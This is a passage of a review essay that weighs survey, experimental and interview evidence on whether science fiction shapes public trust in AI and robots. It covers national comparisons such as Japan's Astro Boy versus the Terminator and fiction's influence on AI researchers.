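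This survey also measured narrative transportation by asking viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt. More immersed viewers were more supportive of altering planets, but not of mind uploading. However, the researchers asked only people who watched science fiction at least a few times a month and scored everyone else zero. The immersion score therefore partly reflects how often people watch, which makes it hard to separate immersion from viewing.

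Fiction may matter more for these technologies because people hear so little about them elsewhere. But it is at least as plausible that people drawn to outlandish ideas watch science fiction, and researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a survey that interviews everyone once.

Small surveys don't help much here because they can't reliably detect weak correlations. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues asked 121 people about real and fictional AI after chatbots had become popular, and 58% expected AI to affect their lives positively. A sample of that size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.25 or more. Detecting one of 0.06, as in the Chapman survey, would require more than 2,000 people.

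### What the associations amount to

The Chapman survey measured fear and the Delaware survey measured support, so their results are compatible. According to *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Delaware report, more than half of Americans worried that AI might eventually threaten humanity's existence, but few thought it would do more harm than good.

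Nader and colleagues came closest to measuring trust itself when they asked whether people would be comfortable with an AI as a caretaker for themselves or a loved one, where a failure could do real harm. About 26% said yes and 51% said no, but the paper doesn't report whether the answers depended on people's views of fiction. The Delaware researchers asked whom people trusted to develop and use AI. They found that 73% trusted university researchers and 35% trusted the federal government, but they didn't relate those answers to viewing either.

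Judging by the surveys, Americans who watch a lot of science fiction are probably not much more hostile to AI in general than other Americans, and probably weren't before ChatGPT either. They are slightly more favourable on some survey questions and slightly less favourable on others. The surveys don't show that the films caused these differences. A particular story could still have a substantial effect, and randomised experiments are a better way to look for one.

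## What do experiments and interviews show about the effect of stories?

Bode et al. (2024) point out in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that scholars have put much more effort into cataloguing stories about intelligent machines than into finding out how audiences respond to them. Most of the relevant experiments are either small or use much less than a story, such as a film still or the phrase "killer robots". People who read or watched a whole story about a robot felt less uneasy about it or had a clearer idea of what it could do, but they were not clearly more willing to use one. Stills and phrases had little effect on their own. In interviews, even people who don't believe the films borrow from them to describe what could go wrong, which the experiments didn't measure.

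### Whole stories

People often find a robot eerie when it looks almost human, a reaction known as the "uncanny valley". Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, tested whether a story could reduce this eeriness. Before meeting Telenoid, a humanlike robot with a pale face and stumps for limbs, some of the 75 participants read a short story about it, some read a leaflet without a plot, and some read nothing. Those who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the other two groups did, according to a summary by OnFiction (2015), a site about the psychology of fiction.

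The leaflet is a useful part of the design because it suggests that the story had an effect that plain information didn't. But groups of about 25 people are only large enough to reliably detect big differences, of around 0.8 standard deviations, and experiments this small tend to overestimate any difference they find. Eeriness is also different from trust, and someone who no longer finds a robot eerie may still refuse to let it look after their father.

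In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues called this the only previous experiment on science fiction and robots, and reported their own, which used full-length films. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film unrelated to robots, in which journalists interview a man building a time machine.

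Those who had seen the robot film reported a much clearer idea of how service robots could help old people. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, or more than one standard deviation. This isn't very surprising, because one of the questions was whether people could name chores that a robot could do for the elderly, and only this group had just watched a robot look after an old man for an hour and a half.

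Willingness to use such a robot hardly differed. The robot-film group scored 0.16 points higher, but the margin of error runs from about a third of a point lower to two thirds of a point higher. If the true difference is that small, an experiment would need more than a thousand people to detect it reliably.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the film had increased acceptance indirectly. It gave people a clearer idea of the robot. People with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the strengths of these links gives an estimated rise of 0.30 points in willingness. The total difference was only 0.16, so other effects of the film must have cancelled about half of that rise. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a robot may also put some people off.

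The later links in this chain are only correlations, because people were randomly assigned to films but not to how appealing they found the idea of a robot. The questions also overlap, since one is about whether people are reluctant to imagine robots supporting the elderly and another is about whether they could imagine using one themselves.

The researchers followed up with the participants about 16 days later, which no other experiment in this section did. The robot-film group was still 0.97 points ahead on clarity and 0.12 points ahead on willingness. So one film can leave people with a picture of a machine that lasts at least two weeks, which is longer than priming would normally explain. Two weeks is too short to test cultivation, though.

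The experiment does not support narrative transportation as an explanation for the film's effect. Both groups were equally absorbed in their films, and the robot film's effect did not depend on how absorbed viewers were, though 56 people are too few to test this properly. The experiment also included only a loyal machine, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about a dangerous invention might have had the opposite effect.

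Kumar and Rukmini (2024) questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science-fiction films and read an article about human–robot interaction. Nearly half of the students thought a technological takeover was realistic. Pintér (2026) points out in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, that nobody knows what the students thought beforehand. They may already have held the same opinion.

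### Film stills and the phrase "killer robots"

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment on a far larger sample, the 1,936 American adults in the March 2020 survey that Brewer and colleagues later used to study viewing habits. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some people also read that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Others read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The rest read both statements or neither.

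People were also randomly assigned to see one of three sets of pictures or no pictures. One set showed an Amazon Echo speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, another showed two real personal robots, and the third showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. There were sixteen combinations of text and pictures, with about 120 people in each. Everyone then answered the questions used to calculate the survey's 0-to-4 support score.

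The pictures made no significant difference by themselves. With around 500 people seeing each set, a difference of 0.2 points would probably have shown up, so a glimpse of the Terminator doesn't seem to change people's opinion of AI much. The text mattered slightly more. People who read the hopeful statement averaged 2.59 and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41, a gap the researchers put at 0.17 standard deviations. Neither group differed significantly from the people who read no statement, who averaged 2.50.

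But the effect of the pictures depended on the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful statement and saw the Echo and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the frightening statement and saw Skynet and Ultron. These were the extremes of sixteen fairly small groups, and chance alone would put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest even if neither text nor pictures mattered. Still, the interaction was statistically significant, and the highest and lowest groups were the ones most people would have predicted.

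Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may need the accompanying text to interpret a picture of a film villain. If so, newspapers that put the Terminator next to an article on AI safety are using the picture where it is most likely to have an effect, since the article is probably already about danger. The film images had no clear effect of their own, and nobody in the experiment watched a film, so Pintér overstates the result by taking it as a sign that science-fiction films could fundamentally influence public acceptance of AI.

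The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a label instead of a picture. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using film imagery to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter investigated this claim through a 2013 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, conducted by the polling company YouGov. They published the results in 2018 and summarised them for Good Authority, a politics site.

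The researchers compared reactions to the term "killer robots" with reactions to more neutral wording. They also asked people which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. If thinking about *The Terminator* turns people against the weapons, those asked about films first should have been more opposed.

There was no significant effect, and the label made no difference either. With 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a shift of less than about nine percentage points. Opposition was high whatever the wording. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* put it at 55% of the sample. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections. Carpenter concluded that people fear killer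 robots because the robots are scary, not because of the name.

Other wording can change opinions about these weapons. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz replied to Carpenter that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. People seem to have responded to a reason for having the weapons, but not to a nickname that sounds like a film.

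Young and Carpenter did find that the heaviest viewers of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and more strongly still if they had answered the film question first. The link with viewing is a survey correlation, and people who choose to watch more science fiction may differ from others in other ways. The effect of question order is better evidence because the order was random. But an effect that appears in one subgroup and not in the whole sample is more likely to be a fluke, and Young and Carpenter call it strong in their summary without saying how large it was.

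It also isn't clear why the order would matter. A list of films might remind fans of Skynet, or it might remind them that they are fans and make them answer as they think a fan should. Pintér adds that people who had watched frightening franchises such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than people who had watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. The content of the films could explain this difference, but so could optimists preferring *Star Trek*.

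### Descriptions and news reports

Young and Carpenter wrote their summary in reply to Ed Finn, who had argued in the *New York Times* that killer-robot stories are a dangerous way to think about AI. Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, later worked with Pat Pataranutaporn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others on an experiment that came closer to measuring trust.

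In this experiment, published in 2023, people read a statement describing a chatbot as caring, manipulative or without motives before they talked to it. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn said that people who imagined the chatbot as caring strongly tended to find it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. He said the caring and neutral statements strongly influenced what people believed about the chatbot, but he didn't say this of the manipulative one, so people may have been less ready to accept that statement.

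The effect was larger with a more sophisticated chatbot. Pataranutaporn also described a feedback loop in which a user's belief affects the conversation, the chatbot responds in kind, and its responses strengthen the belief. For example, someone who expects kindness may write more warmly and get warmer answers.

If two groups talk to the same chatbot and one trusts it more because of a sentence they read beforehand, at least one group's trust doesn't match how reliable the chatbot is, unless the feedback loop gives trusting users better answers.

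But a sentence about a chatbot's motives isn't a story. It has no plot, and people took it as information about the system they were about to use, whereas nobody presents *The Terminator* as a description of a particular chatbot. The experiment shows that people's beliefs about a system affect how they experience it, but it didn't test whether a film can give them such beliefs.

News reports are different again, because readers expect them to be true. For *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 American adults three short texts from science and news websites in spring 2024. Half read about the language models behind ChatGPT, an AI program that detects cervical cancer, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The other half read about research on the same subjects that didn't involve AI: how babies learn language, an experimental treatment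 for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of romantic love. After each text, people rated how much they trusted the advance it described.

Participants in Nikolova and Angrisani's study trusted the AI advances less in every case. The gap was 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships. The relationships gap isn't comparable to the effect that Bingaman and colleagues found for their hopeful and frightening statements, though it is about seven times as large, because it measures how people's opinion of a companion chatbot differs from their opinion of research on brain chemistry. No group rated the AI advances without reading about them, so we can't tell whether reading about AI lowered anyone's trust in it.

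Their results do show that trust depends on what the AI is for. The gap was smallest in medicine, where mistakes could do the most harm, and largest for artificial companions, the subject of *Her*. But the researchers didn't ask about fiction, so any connection with such films is a guess.

### How people talk about the films

In *Science fiction fears?*, Kitzinger and Hughes (2008) started from policymakers' worries about headlines such as "Nano Robocop threat" and examined how people use stories in conversation. They analysed 20 focus groups and 45 interviews in Britain about genetically modified crops, stem-cell research and nanotechnology. Participants often referred to fiction, but many of these references were jokes, criticisms or quick ways of expressing a view they already held. Kitzinger and Hughes therefore warned against treating frequent references to fiction as proof of its influence.

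The focus group discussions don't seem to have been about fiction originally. In *Media Discourses and Framing of Risk*, a related report, Hughes, Kitzinger and Murdock describe asking the groups to put together a typical news bulletin from television pictures. They did not look at how people had used science fiction until a second round of analysis.

In 2010, after interviewing scientists and policymakers, Kitzinger went further. As Pintér summarises her argument, science fiction gives scientists an alibi, because if the public's fears come from films, nobody has to answer them. She also saw a double standard, in which fiction is welcome when it inspires scientists but harmful when it worries everyone else. Kitzinger is right that blaming films is convenient, but that doesn't show whether the films have an effect. People who make fun of a film in front of a group may have been influenced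 by it more than they would admit there.

Hungarian students talked about AI in much the same way. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom were studying science or engineering. Pinter also wrote the Hungarian review. They interviewed half the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without prompting. Of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them, seven still brought it up.

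Some students knew the plots only from jokes or other people. A survey of viewing habits would count them as unexposed, which may be one reason surveys find weak links between watching science fiction and attitudes to AI.

The figure of 50 out of 60 is less striking than it looks because the interviewers asked about robots as well as AI, and they asked students to imagine a very negative future, which encourages people to think of films. As Kitzinger and Hughes warned, people can also mention a film without believing it.

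Most of the students thought that science fiction contains some truth but greatly exaggerates it. Six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Those who thought a catastrophe was possible usually placed it 100 to 200 years away. Most also thought that films portray AI negatively. One student said that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control, but people who count hostile machines in films have put the share at half or less.

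A few students said the films were so negative about AI that they had become more positive about it themselves, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. If many people react like this, a hostile film could raise support for AI in some viewers and lower it in others, and an experimenter who compared only averages could miss both effects. But the evidence is a handful of people explaining their own opinions, and someone who already liked AI would also find the films too negative. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss a real risk when it sounds like the plot of a film.

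### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. They asked separately what the student expected. This let them distinguish what people can imagine from what they believe, which most surveys about AI don't do.

The bad futures that students described had plots involving wars between people and robots, dictatorships run by machines, or people with nothing useful left to do, like the humans in *WALL-E*. About a third of the students sometimes just named a film and assumed that the interviewer knew the rest. One student described a negative future as "Like the Matrix!"

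Most descriptions of good futures were short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer. Others imagined robots that cook and wash the dishes, or houses that respond to spoken commands. Some gave more detail, but they rarely drew it from films. The few positive examples they mentioned were *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*, although only the rich live in the paradise in *Elysium*.

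Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. The students' bad futures were radically unlike the present, while their good futures were mostly like the present but with less housework. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some of those who said the good future was easier explained that they wanted to stay optimistic, so they may have been describing their hopes more than how easy the task was.

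The gap differs from fear, because someone can expect AI to turn out well and still be unable to say what that would look like. Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can't describe a good future will find it hard to argue for one politically. Like the Royal Society, they think vivid but distant catastrophes may draw attention away from existing problems.

Kitzinger's findings about critical audiences are easy to reconcile with those about the Budapest students, who were also critical of films. Vicsek and Pinter add that rejecting a film's version of the future doesn't give anyone a better one.

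The researchers think the gap arises because films offer many ready-made plots for disaster and very few for success. This fits the interviews, but they didn't test it. Disaster may be easier to describe, even for someone who has never heard of the Terminator, because a story needs conflict. Several students gave this as the reason films are so negative. Asking the same people about other subjects would help separate the two explanations. If they could describe a wonderful future for medicine or cities in detail, films about AI would be a more likely cause of the gap. If they were just as vague, the difficulty would have little to do with AI.

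The explanation also has to account for the many loyal robots that researchers have counted in films. Perhaps films have good machines but lack good societies. R2-D2 is helpful, but he lives in a galaxy at war, so a student who wants to describe a better world can't get much from him.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The students in the second round relied less on films. In 2021 and 2022, many had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, so their ideas about AI often came mainly from science fiction. By 2024 and 2025, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney and based their expectations on those tools. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Most had stopped assuming that AI could never make art, and some worried that it was already taking over creative work.

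The two rounds involved different students, so Vicsek and Pinter couldn't observe anyone changing their mind, though several students said their views had shifted. News coverage of AI had also grown a great deal between the rounds, so direct experience may not be the whole explanation.

An earlier study supports the idea that experience with real robots matters. Bruckenberger and colleagues (2013), whose work Pintér describes, found that science fiction had raised people's expectations of robots and could also add to fears that robots would replace or subjugate them. When people met a real robot designed to work in city streets, they adjusted both their expectations and fears to what they saw.

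Some of the Budapest students thought their experience of ChatGPT showed how exaggerated the films were. Others thought that if a machine could already hold a fluent conversation, the films might not be so far-fetched.

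## Do countries with friendlier fictional robots trust AI more?

Japan is the usual test case. Children there grew up with Astro Boy, a robot boy who fights crime, and Doraemon, a robot cat who looks after a schoolboy, while children in English-speaking countries grew up with the Terminator. If such characters shape attitudes, Japanese people should trust intelligent machines more than Americans or Britons do. Direct comparisons give this little support. Two studies from the 2000s found mostly small differences between Japanese and American attitudes to robots, and in a 47-country survey from the winter of 2024–25, Japan ranked second to last in willingness to trust AI.

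### The case for Astro Boy

Osamu Tezuka's Japanese comic *Astro Boy* ran from 1951 to 1981 and was adapted for film and television. A scientist builds the robot to replace his son, then rejects it. Frankenstein's creature takes revenge after being rejected, but Astro Boy finds a kinder mentor and becomes a hero with human feelings. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, mention other heroic machines, including a crime-fighting robot that a boy steers by remote control, and conclude that popular Japanese portrayals of robots have generally been positive. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, add that a good robot in popular Japanese stories may fight a human villain or a bad robot, so the stories don't simply set good humans against evil robots.

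The argument is more persuasive if these stories belong to an older culture. Clockwork puppets that served tea and shot arrows amazed Japanese audiences some 400 years ago. In Shinto, Japan's original religion, spirits can inhabit objects. Several scholars think Japanese thought separates the natural from the artificial less sharply than Western thought does. If so, a machine in human form might seem less of an affront. On this view, Astro Boy passed on to children an ease with robots that Japan already had.

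In interviews that MacDorman and colleagues describe, several Japanese robotics professors and students said that robot heroes in manga had sparked their interest in childhood. Other researchers doubted such claims. Many also mentioned Shinto as a reason for Japan's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing that objects have spirits. Even if the accounts of manga's influence are accurate, they come from people who went into robotics, so they don't show that the wider public trusts robots.

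Japan adopted robots early. By 2000 it had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japanese companies usually retrained workers replaced by robots, whereas American companies more often dismissed them. The Japanese government also saw robots as a way to care for an ageing population. People may accept robots for these reasons without feeling any affection for them.

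Japanese fiction may not be friendlier overall, since Astro Boy and the Terminator are famous examples and not necessarily typical ones. In Maynard's count of AI films, American films were less dystopian than Japanese ones, although he didn't count comics, where Astro Boy began.

### Attitudes to robots

In an early comparison, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) found that Japanese respondents worried more than Dutch and Chinese respondents about how robots might affect society, contrary to the stereotype that Japanese people are especially comfortable with robots.

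In the larger 2007 study, Bartneck and colleagues asked 467 people from seven countries to rate 14 statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The statements covered dealing with robots, robots' effect on society, and robots with emotions. A higher score means a more negative attitude.

| Country | People | Dealing with robots | Effect on society | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
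| United Kingdom | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Americans were the least negative about dealing with robots and about robots' effect on society. Japan did not differ significantly from the United States or the United Kingdom on any of the three measures, but the study included so few Americans and Britons that it could have missed differences of up to about half a point.

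Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese are concerned about the impact of robots on society. Their figures give this little support, because Japan was the third least negative of the seven countries on that measure and significantly less negative than Germany. The 2005 gap between Japan and both the Netherlands and China had also disappeared. Japan did have the most negative score on emotions, which counts against the argument that friendly fictional robots build trust, because Astro Boy is a robot with feelings. But on that score Japan differed significantly only from Germany, and the difference was barely significant.

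The samples also limit the study. About half the participants came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and fans had more positive attitudes than other people. Fans made up 60% of the Japanese group and 63% of the American group, so the two groups are at least comparable, but neither represents its country.

To avoid a sample of robot fans, MacDorman and colleagues emailed randomly chosen members of the academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University. In total, 479 people in the United States and 237 in Japan took part. Because 95% of the Japanese participants were men, the fairest comparison is between the men in each country.

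Both groups preferred people to robots. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. On a warmth scale from −5 to +5, the Japanese rated robots 0.94 and the Americans 0.42. The Americans also rated robots as slightly unsafe, while the Japanese were neutral. These differences fit the Astro Boy argument, but they are only about half a point each.

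People who think of their country as robot-friendly may give the answer they believe is expected. MacDorman and colleagues therefore added the implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort items. A participant presses one key for silhouettes of robots or weapons and another for silhouettes of people or harmless objects, and then the pairings switch. Someone who sorts faster when robots and weapons share a key probably associates the two. A second version replaced the weapons and harmless objects with unpleasant and pleasant words.

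The men in the two countries had identical scores on pleasantness, and both groups associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, but the Americans did so more strongly (0.23, compared with 0.15 for the Japanese, where 0 means no preference). Films like The Terminator could explain this difference, but it may also reflect real machines, since the researchers note that American robotics has received more military money. Age made a bigger difference than country, with participants aged about 44 or over scoring 0.26 and younger ones 0.14.

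The test can also pick up associations that people have absorbed from their culture but don't believe. American films could have left viewers quick to connect robots with weapons without making them afraid of robots. When asked directly, the Americans were more inclined than the Japanese to say that people are more threatening than robots.

One result could reflect the influence of fiction in both countries. People who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them (1.53) than people with some familiarity did (0.45), a bigger gap than the one between Japan and the United States. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that people who don't know real robots may be picturing characters from popular culture, while a researcher may be thinking of laboratory equipment. But they didn't ask participants what they had pictured, and the unfamiliar group also preferred people to robots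 more strongly.

### Trust in AI today

Both of those studies concern robots, which have bodies, rather than AI software such as ChatGPT. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is the best recent comparison of trust in AI. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Its measure of trust covers willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it.

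| Country | Willing to trust AI | Rank for seeing AI as trustworthy | Rank for optimism about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 76% | 2nd | 1st |
| China | 68% | 3rd | 2nd |
| South Korea | 44% | 23rd | 24th |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 30th | 41st |
| United States | 41% | 36th | 40th |
| Japan | 28% | 33rd | 43rd |

With about 1,000 people per country, the small differences between South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could be due to chance. Japan's 28% is too far below them to be due to chance, and only Finland scored lower.

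Excitement varied even more. Only 37% of people in Japan felt excited about AI, compared with 75% in South Korea and more than 80% in China. A larger share of people were also worried in Japan (70%) than in China (43%).

Britain fits the stereotype of the nervous English-speaking country better. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons in the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries surveyed. Only 29% said such products excited them. The question differs from the Melbourne one, so the percentages aren't comparable.

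Japan's rank also depends on the survey question. It ranked slightly above the United States for seeing AI systems as trustworthy, but far fewer Japanese people were willing to trust them. Even if friendly robots in fiction improve people's opinion of machines, they may not make people more willing to depend on one.

### Other reasons why countries differ

Income divides the countries much more clearly than fiction does. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and attitudes were still generally more favourable in emerging economies after adjusting for age and education. Nigeria came first with 79%. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that new technology matters more to these countries' economic development. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, on the 2025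 AI Monitor, similarly found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to have the highest expectations that it would help their economies. But income can't explain why Japan trusts AI less than South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are also advanced economies.

Trust in institutions may explain more. When the University of Melbourne and KPMG modelled what drives trust in AI, the strongest influence was people's belief that existing rules and safeguards were adequate, together with their confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Expected benefits came second. This makes sense because people who rely on an AI system usually rely on a company too. But all the answers came from the same questionnaire, and someone who already likes AI may also be more likely to call the safeguards adequate, so the model can't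 establish which attitude came first.

People who use AI more also trust it more (a correlation of 0.48), perhaps because use builds trust and trust encourages use. People in emerging economies report more use and more training. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that exposure may instead make people in Japan more negative about robots, because they see more of them, especially in the media, and may know their shortcomings better. Their own data on direct contact don't fit this very well, because the Aibo fans who had played with the robot dog were less negative than those who hadn't.

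Some of the differences may also come from how people answer surveys and who takes them. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed eight countries, warns that Indian survey panels are especially prone to giving socially desirable answers. Online panels in developing countries also contain too many city dwellers. The Indian respondents in that survey were 70% male and averaged 30 years old, while the Americans averaged 44. The University of Melbourne and KPMG matched their samples to national statistics on age and sex where they could, but they also surveyed people online, so India's 76% probably overstates trust among Indians as a whole.

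Japanese respondents may prefer the middle of a scale. The middle answer to the Melbourne trust question ("neither willing nor unwilling") doesn't count as trust, but the middle answer to the questions about emotions ("moderately") counts as being worried or excited. This habit would therefore lower Japan's trust score and raise its worry score, which matches the results. It would also raise the excitement score, but that was only 37%, so the habit can't be the whole explanation.

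Translation is harder to check. The Melbourne researchers had one translator translate the questions into each language and another translate them back into English. Bartneck and colleagues did much the same, starting from Japanese. This catches outright mistakes, but a word such as "trust" or "worried" can translate back correctly and still be stronger in one language than in the other.

### What remains of the argument

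These comparisons count against the idea that a country's best-loved robots largely decide whether its people trust AI. Japan is near the bottom despite its friendly fictional robots. Japanese attitudes have also changed too fast for childhood stories to be their main cause. The share of Japanese people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024.

Astro Boy could still have had a smaller effect. Japan might trust AI even less without it, and a comparison of countries can't rule this out, because there is no otherwise identical country that grew up without the comics. A high score for Japan would not have proved that the comics increased trust, either. Tezuka's readers may have loved a kind robot because they already liked machines, which would be the selection effect on a national scale.

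Researchers could learn more by comparing people within Japan. If Astro Boy affects attitudes toward AI, Japanese adults who read robot comics as children should see AI differently from people of the same age and background who didn't. The effect should also be stronger for humanoid robots, which resemble Astro Boy, than for software that screens job applicants.

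## Does fiction shape the people who build AI?

Some AI researchers say that science fiction drew them into the field, and the makers of a few well-known products have said they had a film or television series in mind. Nobody has measured how common this is. The evidence is mostly one small set of interviews, two counts of references to science fiction in computing papers, and the recollections of famous engineers. Fiction also seems to make some researchers skeptical of the idea that people could lose control of AI, because it sounds to them like a film plot.

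### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. Their pilot study, *What AI researchers read* (2022), found that literature played a role in what the researchers study, why they chose the career, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine future societies.

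In *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022), one researcher said that a career in cognitive robotics had appealed largely because of Asimov's stories, which feature a robot psychologist named Susan Calvin. Another, who works on network technology, said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* influenced his team's research when it came out. It didn't give the team its research ideas, but it made them think about a cooler interface.

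The interviewees also used fiction to communicate. Many said they had to know stories such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* to talk to the public, if only to explain why their own work is nothing like these stories. Colleagues also use science fiction as a shared language. One of the main British AI research centres has named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a hint that she ought to read them. Dillon worries that such references make people who don't know the books feel excluded, especially as white Anglo-American men seem to have written most of these books.

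Much of this influence comes from fiction without loyal or rebellious machines. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with human emotions, said that Agatha Christie's novels had improved her understanding of how people behave. Another interviewee credited *Madame Bovary* with helping to develop an ethical self-awareness. The same may be true of the field's founders. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of one founder, Herbert Simon, to argue that literature influenced his life and work. But Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, doubted that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wanted to "forge the gods". In *Pamela McCorduck*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, she described them as cognitive psychologists who wanted to simulate aspects of human intelligence.

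Twenty interviews are enough to find out what kinds of influence exist, but far too few to find out how common each kind is. If one AI researcher in ten had chosen the career because of a novel, a random sample of twenty would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. But if two of the twenty reported that influence, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The sample also may not have been random. Dillon doesn't explain in her summary how she and Schaffer-Goddard recruited the researchers, and people who love novels are probably more willing to be interviewed about them.

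### Fictional robots in computing papers

Counting references in published papers doesn't depend on who agrees to be interviewed. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched 5,812 papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people interact with computers, for six spellings of "science fiction" (*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, 2018). They found the term in 83 papers, and 51 of those used it only once.

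The reference was trivial in 31 of the 83 papers. Some, for example, reported study participants' favourite genres. That leaves 52 papers, or about 0.9% of the total, in which science fiction had some bearing on the research. A few of these used it as a source of ideas. One team suggested borrowing hand gestures from science-fiction films, reasoning that film-makers have to invent gestures an audience will understand at once. Others used it as decoration. One paper on conflict between people and machines took its title from HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut.

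The search would have missed a paper that mentioned HAL without using the words "science fiction". In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) instead searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for 18 famous robots. They chose the robots from the Robot Hall of Fame at Carnegie Mellon University and a user-made list on the Internet Movie Database. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications between 1973 and 2017. The library held about 490,000 records at the start of 2018, so roughly one in 4,800 mentioned any of the 18 robots in a relevant way.

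Most of the mentions were neutral or utopian. Philosophical papers mentioned the robots more often than technical or theoretical ones, and the robots' voices and dialogue were becoming a popular subject. So when computer scientists write about fictional robots, they seldom dwell on rebellion. Friendly robots may inspire them more, but someone who wants readers to like a new robot also has good reason to compare it with a friendly one.

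Neither count can show how much influence fiction has. An engineer who got an idea from a film may not mention it in a scientific paper for fear of looking frivolous. Another may add R2-D2 to the introduction after finishing the work. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that fictional portrayals affect how researchers imagine the capabilities and limits of what they are building. She points to the magical or superhuman language they use, as when Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, likened his company's game-playing system AlphaZero to a chess-playing alien. But he made that comparison after AlphaZero was built, and it doesn't show that stories about aliens affected the system's design.

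### A comparison with astronomers

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers' taste in fiction on a large scale, though in 2018 the Royal Society listed such a survey as work to be done. *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations* (Stanway, 2022) comes closer to this for astronomers. Stanway began with her own research group at the University of Warwick, where 29 of the 36 people who answered in February 2021 were fans of science fiction or had taken inspiration from it.

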